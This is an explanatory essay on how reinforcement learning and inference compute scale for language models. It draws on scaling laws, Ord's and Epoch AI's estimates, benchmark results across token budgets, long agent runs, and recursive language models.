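Each attempt includes the model's reasoning, so training also favors useful habits such as checking a result. A model with these habits can make good use of a longer answer. OpenAI previewed its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* describes two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its scores on AIME, an American high school mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20 to 80 percent with roughly 100 times the inference compute, and from about 33 to 66 percent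 with roughly 100 times the reinforcement learning compute.

Ord attributes most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to longer answers. In one of his examples, training let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and using those extra tokens raised its score much more than the training did at a fixed length.

### The ceiling on reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a scaling law for this training:

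score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the score before it starts. A is the ceiling on the score, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale of compute.

Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, its ceiling is 60 percent, C_mid is 1,000 chip-hours and B is 1. The score reaches 40 percent after 1,000 chip-hours, 56 percent after 10,000 and just under 60 percent after 100,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds less than 4 points.

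The researchers tested the law by training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

The training method can change a model's ceiling. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Longer answers during training also raised it, although progress was slower at first. The law also assumes a fixed set of training problems. Khatri and colleagues increased compute by training repeatedly on about 53,000 problems, so part of the flattening may come from a lack of new problems.

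### Does reinforcement learning buy less than pretraining?

In October 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale much further. His estimate has three steps:

1. In the o1 charts, the curve for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the one for inference. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute therefore takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.
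2. Earlier estimates suggest that it takes about 1,000 times the inference compute to match 100 times the pretraining compute, which is roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next up to GPT-4.
3. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so matching one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning provides much less information than pretraining for the same compute. In pretraining, the model learns from the correct next token at every position, whereas in reinforcement learning it may generate several thousand tokens and learn only whether the answer was right.

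Scaling up reinforcement learning at first added little to total training compute because developers had used so little for it. If reinforcement learning takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 percent. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were equal for Grok 4 in July 2025.

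The millionfold figure is sensitive to small errors because it combines several rough ratios. If reinforcement learning needed one and a half times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 30,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and that the slopes rest on few data points. Better training methods can also make the curve steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. Doubling the slope in the o1 chart would cut Ord's estimate from a millionfold to a thousandfold. But Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI, so their result shows only that the slope can change.

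Epoch AI's other objection is that, although developers pay for longer answers every time someone uses the model, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by an estimated 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Falling costs help people who can wait, but the hardest tasks can still be expensive when a model first becomes able to do them, and Epoch AI agrees with Ord that such tasks often require long outputs.

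Ord concluded that inference was the only form of compute still worth scaling, because he believed that pretraining had stalled. That premise is now outdated, since losses at OpenAI and Anthropic fell faster in 2026 than before.

### What caused the acceleration of 2024?

If reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are a new source of progress, capability should have risen faster after they arrived. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later models. For three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. All three measures focus on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

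In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. If that date is right, reasoning models cannot have started the acceleration, because the o1 preview came five months later. But individual scores are too uncertain to establish the month. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, scored 127, with a plausible range of 117 to 130. METR's time horizon measures the length of task that models can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. Its growth sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, a month after the preview.

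Developers expanded reinforcement learning, gave models more inference compute and trained them to write out their reasoning, all within a few months, so even an exact date would not identify the cause.

The difference in timing between developers is more informative. OpenAI's scores sped up a year before Anthropic's, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that each got one boost from large-scale reinforcement learning. A shared cause, such as better chips, should have affected both at about the same time. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its scores sped up. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic did not substantially expand the training until later, which outsiders cannot check.

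If the boost came from raising reinforcement learning from almost nothing to the scale of pretraining, repeating it would cost developers more. Progress need not slow down, however. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* argues that companies constantly move effort to whatever works best, so the existing trend already includes such shifts. By the same reasoning, better training tasks may keep progress on trend without lifting it higher.

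### Which benchmarks level off with more tokens

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how far extra inference compute helps. They gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, up to 30 million tokens and 999 answer submissions per attempt on five benchmarks. They also used earlier results from two hacking tests, which covered some other models. When a model's context reached 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier text with a summary.

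The table compares each benchmark's usual token budget with the largest one tested. The fifth column, calculated from the others, makes the benchmarks comparable. "Still improving" means a model was gaining at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens when it reached the limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving |
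|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | mostly newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | all six |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | some |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | some |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | none |
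| Short hacking exercises | not given | 50 million | not given | not given | all ten |
| The Last Ones (a long simulated attack) | not given | 100 million | not given | not given | three of five |

TerminalBench shows only a small total gain because its usual budget is close to the limit. Only HealthBench shows a clear plateau, which models reached within 16,000 tokens. Using more than 600 times as many tokens barely improved their scores.

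On FrontierMath, newer models levelled off later, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off first. This result rests on 12 problems, so the average gain of 11.7 points equals less than one and a half more problems solved. The pattern does not hold on SWE-Bench Pro, where there is no clear order by age, or on The Last Ones, where the oldest and newest models both levelled off, the oldest at a low score and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one.

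Newer models show clearer gains in what they achieve with a large inference budget than in token efficiency. They solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that allowed a comparison with older models, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. A test with a small budget can therefore understate progress.

The scoring makes extra tokens look more useful than they would be to many users. It counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, and in half the attempts the software told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Programmers with good tests have similar feedback, but people asking open questions usually don't.

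Developers can also divide an inference compute budget among several independent attempts. At the largest budgets, replacing one long attempt with ten short ones raised the share of tasks with at least one correct answer from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67 to 70 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models tended to benefit less, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long attempt.

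### Long runs and notes outside the context window

In one long attempt, a model can build on its earlier work, but only if it can keep track of that work. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tests this with 134 tasks in science, programming, mathematics and other fields. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours and can submit results for feedback as they go. Average scores followed an S-shaped curve much like Khatri and colleagues', with working time in place of compute. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of a 12-hour run to within about 1 point. Several other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, so the results support diminishing returns more strongly than this particular formula.

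On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate 2-hour runs scored 36.1. The agent therefore benefited from what it had learned earlier in the task, as well as from having more chances to succeed.

Agents can keep that experience in their context window or in notes and files outside it. One experiment tested whether a larger window still helps when an agent has notes. Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens, and could use the same outside files and summaries in both cases. The larger window led by 5.8 points after 2 hours and by 4.4 points after 12 hours.

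Notes therefore did not fully replace context, although the gap narrowed slightly. A lead of 4.4 points is modest but could be worth several hours of work, since Opus 4.8 with the larger window gained 5.6 points across all 134 tasks between the fourth and twelfth hours. The comparison covers only one model, and another might take better or worse notes.

### Recursive language models

An agent can also avoid reading a long input directly. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, proposed a method that works as follows:

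1. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only basic facts about it, such as its length and its first few words.
2. The model writes code to search the input, cut it into pieces or print short extracts.
3. The code can call a language model on any piece, including in a loop that covers thousands of pieces.
4. The results go into other variables, so they do not fill the main model's context.
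5. The main model repeats these steps until it has stored a final answer.

Ordinary agents can also delegate work to other agents, but they usually have to write out each assignment. A loop can create far more assignments than a model could write individually. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a related design in which the model opens a fresh context for each subproblem and returns only the answer.

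Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5, which has a 272,000-token context window, on four tasks. Two involve answering questions, one about program code and the other about a collection of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires classifying almost every entry in a list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing almost every pair of entries.

| Method | Code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Documents (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
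|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive method with calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

On the two tasks with inputs longer than the context window, an ordinary coding agent did slightly better than the recursive method. Most of the benefit on those tasks came from keeping the text outside the context. Calls to other models mattered more when the answer depended on almost every entry. The comparison with summaries is somewhat unfair, because a much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, wrote them.

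*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small replication with 20 examples per test, found that recursion can also lower scores. On OOLONG, recursion raised DeepSeek V3.2's score from 0 to 42 percent but lowered Kimi K2's from 87 to 60 percent. DeepSeek's gain is doubtful because, according to Wang's notes, the model had found the answers without recursion but had written them in the wrong format. On a simple search task that DeepSeek already solved every time, recursion lowered its score to 85 percent and increased the average time from 3.6 to 89 seconds.

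### Do better base models gain more?

The most direct evidence about reinforcement learning comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on human games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve puzzles. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on models with 20 million to 680 million parameters.

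Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Kaplan objected that loss cannot measure what reinforcement learning adds, but here pretraining loss predicted which models would score highest afterward. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute also helped more if a model had trained on more games. Model size had a similar but weaker effect. Increasing size therefore helped mainly by making the model better before reinforcement learning began, which more data could also do.

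In a simulation based on the fitted law, reinforcement learning did not replace pretraining as compute budgets grew. Its best share of compute rose only from about 20 to 28 percent as the best model size grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters, and most of the rest still went to pretraining. Longer pretraining had the same benefit in mathematics in a separate experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, but that experiment did not vary model size.

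Experiments with larger models support the same conclusion. Khatri and colleagues applied their reinforcement learning method to Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Its performance ceiling was much higher than the 8-billion-parameter model's, and it passed that model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The two models also differ in design and pretraining, so size may not explain the whole gap.

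*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and repeats each run three times. Larger models generally learned more from the same compute, but the advantage shrank among the largest models. The 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first because each training step used less compute, so it could take more of them.

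The evidence for inference compute is thinner. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models do more with a large inference budget, but the sizes of those models are not public. Wang reports that in the recursive experiments, Qwen3 8B rose from 0 to 24 percent on OOLONG, and a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 36 to 48 percent. The small model gained more points but still scored lower than the large one had without recursion.

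The gains from a larger model also have to outweigh its higher price per token. If it uses ten times as many active parameters, the same inference budget buys only about a tenth as many tokens. On the steep part of the o1 curve, that would lower the AIME score by about 30 points, so the larger model would have to score 30 points higher at equal length to break even. On a benchmark like HealthBench, where extra tokens add almost nothing, the larger model would be the better use of the money even if it scored only slightly higher.
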